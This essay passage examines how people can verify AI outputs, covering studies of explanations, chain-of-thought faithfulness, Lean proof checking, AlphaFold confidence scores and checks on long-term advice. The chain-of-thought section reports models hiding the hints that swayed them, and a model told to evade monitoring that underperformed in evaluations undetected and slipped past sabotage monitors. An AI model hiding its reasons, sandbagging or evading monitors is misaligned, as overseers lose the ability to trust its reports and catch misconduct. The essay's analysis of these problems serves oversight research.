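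Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which the program was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 online workers. Those who passed a screening test judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from the American law school admission test. Everyone except a control group saw the program's answer and its confidence. Some also saw an explanation. For the reviews, this was usually highlighting on the words that had most influenced the program.

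On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the program 84%. People who saw its answers and confidence reached 89%, and people who also saw explanations reached 88%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Explanations brought no significant gain on the other tasks either. When the program was wrong, explaining its answer made people less accurate on the beer reviews and the logic questions, but about 5% more accurate on the book reviews. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could see the program's mistakes about books for themselves and learned to rely on it less.

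Vaccaro and colleagues' review of 106 experiments supports the same conclusion. It reports results as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation. People working with AI scored 0.64 higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than whichever of the two, person or AI, did better alone. Explanations of the AI's output made no significant difference to either figure.

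One experiment in the review suggests why checking gets harder as programs improve. It used the same procedure for several tasks, with a program that was right 73% of the time. On fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the program, so they would have done better by copying its answers. On pictures of birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the program. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better than a program at a task are also better at judging when to trust it. If so, human review works best on tasks that people already do better than the program.

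The 2024 review covered experiments up to mid-2023. Its successor, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), covers 420 papers on generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. It found a similar pattern, with a gain of 0.53 over people alone and a shortfall of 0.35 against the better partner. Unlike in the 2024 review, explanations went with larger gains over people alone. This finding is exploratory, because experiments that included explanations may also have differed in other ways. Explanations could also produce such gains by persuading people to follow a program that is usually right, and the paper does not report a similar link between explanations and performance against the better partner.

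In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) measured how often people accepted right answers and how often they accepted wrong ones. The participants were high school graduates, who judged the language model DeepSeek R1's answers to science and mathematics problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Most could not solve the problems themselves. Each person judged eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement. Each group had 25 people. The last column shows the gap between the two acceptance rates.

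| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points |
| An argument for it | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points |
| Arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points |
| A summary of the model's reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points |

Palod and colleagues conclude that the model's reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them, and that only arguments on both sides help. Their data support a weaker claim. People who saw both sides accepted the fewest wrong answers, but every kind of explanation widened the gap between how often people accepted right answers and how often they accepted wrong ones. The full reasoning widened it as much as the two-sided arguments did. Each percentage rests on about 100 judgements, so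 a 10-point difference between two groups could easily be chance. Even the best groups judged only about 60% of the answers correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

The participants also said that what they saw helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer 83% of the time for the one-sided arguments and 56.5% of the time for the full reasoning. But a different model had written the one-sided arguments afterwards, so they could not have been a record of how DeepSeek R1 reached its answers. Schuster and Boge expect users deciding whether to trust a prediction to prefer an explanation that is easy to grasp over a more faithful one, a preference that would have led people to the less faithful explanation in this experiment.

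A perfectly faithful explanation is also limited because, as Oh and Jin argue, it describes the network and not the disease. If EchoNext flagged a patient because of a faint electrical disturbance from the ward's equipment, a faithful explanation would identify the disturbance whether or not it had anything to do with disease.

If the doctor recognises the disturbance, the explanation has helped her catch an error. Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld have argued that explanations help mainly by letting a person verify the answer. For example, a reader can see that a highlighted sentence in a beer review is a complaint. But she has to look, and *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-assisted fact-checking, notes that in earlier experiments few people inspected the sources behind an AI's answer, even when they had links to them.

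Verifying becomes harder as the program's knowledge moves further from the user's. Truong, Puranam and Tsetlin (2025), in *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable*, describe an explainer who has to connect a new idea with something the listener already knows, but cannot see what that is. If the explainer has $N$ concepts, all connected with one another, and the listener shares $K$ of them, the explainer will on average need

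$$\frac{N}{K+1}$$

attempts to find a shared one. With 1,000 concepts, that is 10 attempts if the listener shares 99 of them and 100 attempts if she shares nine. The listener may sensibly give up first, even though both sides are honest and an explanation exists. The model makes explanation look harder than it usually is, because real teachers begin with what a listener probably knows. Truong and colleagues infer that people will often have to trust a system they cannot get an adequate explanation from. That follows only if they have no other way to check its answers.

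### The reasoning a language model writes out

Many language models now write out their apparent reasoning in a series of steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A network such as EchoNext cannot do this. But a language model generates this text in the same way as it generates the answer, and the text may leave out whatever determined the answer.

Researchers test whether a model's stated reasoning reveals what influenced its answer. They ask the model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint added, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the reasoning mentions the hint.

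Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the best-known test of this kind in 2025. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that when a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so length and detail don't show that reasoning is honest. The researchers also trained models with rewards for exploiting hints. These models came to rely on the hints more, but mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

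At such rates, silence about a hint means little. Suppose a hint determines a model's answer in 30% of cases, and the model mentions it in a quarter of those cases and in no others. When the reasoning does not mention the hint, the chance that it determined the answer is still

$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.75}{0.3 \times 0.75 + 0.7} \approx 24\%.$$

If the model mentioned nine in ten of the hints that swayed it, the chance would fall to about 4%.

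Some models come close to that. Young ran the test on 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% and depended more on model family and training method than on size. They also varied with the kind of hint, and models acknowledged only 35.5% of those Young classes as "consistency" hints. A simple keyword count found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only about 28.6% of the final answers, so a user who reads only the answer will miss most of them.

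These rates depend on how researchers count. Young had earlier classified the same 10,276 cases by three methods and got overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. Results for the same model also differ between studies, with 39% for DeepSeek R1 in one and 59% in another. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that R1 described the influence of a cue 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without training in reasoning, so that training evidently helps.

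Written reasoning can be useful even when it is incomplete. A model can follow a hint without mentioning it, but may be unable to complete a long and difficult task without writing out steps. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI therefore argued in 2025 that monitoring these steps can catch misconduct even if they do not reflect everything inside the model. A written plan to cheat is good evidence of cheating, but innocent-looking steps are weaker evidence of innocence, and their strength as evidence depends on whether the model could have left such a plan out.

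More recent models seem better able to do that. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, the model has more control over its chain of thought than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no sign of hidden messages in ordinary-looking text, and thinks the risk may largely be limited to tasks that need little reasoning. It also reports that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol. Because Astra was following instructions to evade monitoring, the tests don't show how often it hides anything in normal use. They still make a clean chain of thought weaker evidence than it was with earlier models, and OpenAI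 itself calls for auditing methods that don't depend on it.

Models may also come to rely less on the written steps. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped transformers, a design that runs data through the same layers several times so the model can do more of its work before it writes anything. Several safety researchers told the magazine they were less worried about Astra's own reasoning than that other companies would follow Astra and take the design further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all.

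### Checking the result

Some answers are hard to find but easy to check. Factoring 8,051 by hand takes a while, but anyone given 83 and 97 can confirm the answer with one multiplication. The check works equally well whether the answer came from a mathematician, a neural network or a lucky guess. The most thorough attempts to check results this way have been in mathematics.

Four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring regions share a colour. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved this result, the four-colour theorem, in 1976. They showed that a smallest map needing five colours would have to contain at least one of nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions. They then used a computer to check that such a map could not contain any of these arrangements, so no such map exists. Appel and Haken acknowledged that nobody can check the proof without a computer.

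The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that the computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem changed what a proof is. A mathematician can follow a traditional proof from beginning to end, but a crucial step in this one rests on the report that a machine ran and gave a certain result, which is more like an experiment. If he is right, people know the theorem partly from experience, and not all mathematical knowledge is a priori, meaning independent of experience.

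In 1998 Tyler Burge replied that people's default entitlement to believe what others tell them can also cover a computer's printout. Someone who accepts the theorem this way does not need evidence about the machine as a premise, so her knowledge can still be a priori. Duede and Davey, in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, agree with Burge about Appel and Haken's program, because it only automated the kinds of steps human mathematicians take. They deny that the same holds for a modern language model, because its opacity prevents anyone from recognising its calculations as mathematical reasoning. They think attaching a proof-checker that checks proofs the way humans do can remove this obstacle.

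Whether her knowledge is a priori matters little to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true. People also make mistakes when they check long proofs by hand. But Tymoczko was right that a fault in the program could have spoiled the result without any reader noticing. In his *Letter to Mathematical Intelligencer* (1986), the computer scientist John McCarthy proposed a remedy that relied more on the computer. Mathematicians should write a program for the theorem, prove that it outputs yes only if the theorem is true, and have a proof-checking program check that proof. In 2005 Georges Gonthier announced a version of the whole proof that a computer had checked step by step.

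Gonthier used a proof assistant called Coq, and many mathematicians now use another called Lean. The user, or a language model, writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language. Lean translates the proof into very small steps. A compact part of the program called the kernel then checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, and rejects the proof if any step fails. Because the kernel checks every step, it doesn't matter how large or opaque the source of the proof is. Users still have to trust the kernel, the computer that runs it and the axioms it starts from, but they can reduce that trust by running the proof through a second checker that somebody else wrote.

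The kernel cannot tell whether the formal statement means what its author intended. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 is 0. Lean will therefore accept a proof that for any two natural numbers $a$ and $b$,

$$a - b = 0 \quad\text{or}\quad b - a = 0.$$

In ordinary arithmetic this is false for 3 and 5. A definition can also contradict itself. If an author accidentally defines a class of maps that cannot exist, every claim about all maps of that class is provable, just as every claim about all odd numbers that are even is true because there are no such numbers. So someone who understands the subject has to read the statement and the definitions it relies on. These are usually much shorter than the proof, though in advanced mathematics they can still be long.

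On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026) reports that OpenAI warned of possible errors in the results without formal proofs. Many manuscripts came with Lean proofs. A mathematician can check these by running Lean's kernel herself, then concentrate on whether the formal statement matches the manuscript's claim. The manuscripts without Lean proofs need an expert to read the argument and look for gaps.

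Errors will collect among the manuscripts that lack formal proofs, because the kernel rejects false theorems. Suppose a model writes 100 manuscripts, of which 90 are right, and produces correct formal proofs for 60. All 10 wrong manuscripts are then among the remaining 40, so only 75% of those are right. A reader who expected them all to be right because the other 60 were would be far too confident.

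### Experiments, samples and events

Few subjects have anything like a kernel, but in some, experiments can check a predictor's outputs. AlphaFold, a neural network from Google DeepMind, predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from the sequence of its building blocks, amino acids. Laboratories can determine the shape independently, for instance by scattering X-rays off crystals of the protein. In a 2020 competition, the organisers compared predictions with structures that the competitors had not seen, and many of AlphaFold's predictions were about as accurate as the experiments.

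AlphaFold also gives each amino acid in a prediction a confidence score from 0 to 100, which estimates how closely that part will match an experimental structure. This partly answers Alvarado's complaint that a record of success does not reveal which outputs are wrong. A biologist can rely on the parts with high scores and treat the rest as guesses, without knowing how the network works. But the score is also an output of the network, so it needs its own record of success. In 2024 Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues compared predictions with experimental data and found that many matched remarkably well, but that even some parts with very high confidence were wrong. They advised biologists to treat the predictions as exceptionally useful hypotheses. A chemist designing a drug to fit a pocket in a protein should therefore confirm the pocket's shape.

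When checking every output would take too long, people can check a random sample. In *AutoAnalysis*, AI agents found the papers, decided which to include and extracted the numbers. Vaccaro and colleagues checked 30 papers at each stage themselves and had a model from another company check random samples of 30. Its decisions matched 90% of those about abstracts and 83% of those about full papers, and it found no wrong mean, standard deviation or sample size in the 30 papers whose numbers it checked. By the formula for clean records, the absence of errors in that sample is compatible with errors in nearly 10% of papers. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that the two models may also make the same mistakes, so they want larger audits by independent people.

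An advantage of forecasts is that events eventually show whether they were right. A weather forecaster and the people who rely on her learn the next day whether it rained. But the length of the delay matters a great deal. If a program makes ten forecasts a year and each takes ten years to check, it will take 20 years to collect a record of 100. By then its developers will have replaced it many times, so the record will be about a program that is no longer used.

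### Advice that nobody can check

Suppose a government asks a language model how to reform its pension system for the next 50 years. Nobody can prove the answer correct or run an experiment long enough to test it. Even after 50 years, people will see only what happened under the chosen policy, not what would have happened under the others. The advice also depends on values, such as how much today's workers should give up for people not yet born. The government may still be tempted to follow the advice because the model is so good at mathematics, programming and short-term forecasts.

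Let $S$ be the model's success on tasks that people can check, and $T$ the claim that its skill extends to long-term policy. Then

$$\frac{P(T \mid S)}{P(\text{not } T \mid S)} = \frac{P(T)}{P(\text{not } T)} \times \frac{P(S \mid T)}{P(S \mid \text{not } T)}.$$

If a model skilled only at checkable tasks would have succeeded at them as often as one with broader skill, the last fraction is one and the odds do not change. The successes show that the model is competent at some tasks, but they do not by themselves show that its competence extends to pensions.

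People often infer someone's skill on hard questions from their work on simpler ones. A finance minister may listen to an economist partly for this reason, and that seems reasonable, since people who reason well about one subject often reason well about related ones. Similarly, a model that is good at many different checkable tasks may have some general ability. This is a reason to start with higher odds that its skill extends to policy. The reason is stronger if the model does well on kinds of task that were absent from its training.

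But training may also make a model behave differently on checkable and uncheckable tasks. Developers can reward correct answers when they can check them, but when they can't, they often reward answers that people like. Palod and colleagues suspect that rewarding answers people like is why one-sided explanations were so persuasive in their experiment. A model trained in both ways could give correct answers in mathematics but merely convincing ones about pensions, and its perfect record in mathematics would not reveal the difference.

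Evidence of a model's reliability on a task has to come from closer tasks. Researchers could sort forecasts by how long it takes to learn the outcome and see whether the model's advantage over human experts shrinks as the delay grows. If the advantage is large at one month, small at one year and absent at five years, nobody should expect it to return at 50 years. They could also train a model only on documents from before 1980, ask it about the pension reforms of that time, and compare its answers with what happened. Some of these questions should look uncheckable, even though the testers know the answers, so that the model cannot detect the test.

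Another method is to look for contradictions. If a model gives a 40% chance that a dam will fail by 2050 and a 30% chance that it will fail by 2060, at least one of the figures is wrong, and we can tell without waiting to see whether the dam fails. In 2023 Lukas Fluri, Daniel Paleka and Florian Tramèr used such checks on a chess program that plays far better than any human. They found that it sometimes evaluated equivalent positions differently, so they could expose its errors without being able to beat it. Passing these checks doesn't show that a model is right, because its answers can be consistent and still wrong.

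A government can also ask the model to include predictions that can be checked soon, such as how many people will take early retirement in the first year of the reform. If these are badly wrong, the government can stop before committing to the rest of the advice. Accurate predictions would give it more reason to trust the model about the second year, but not much more reason to trust it about the fiftieth.
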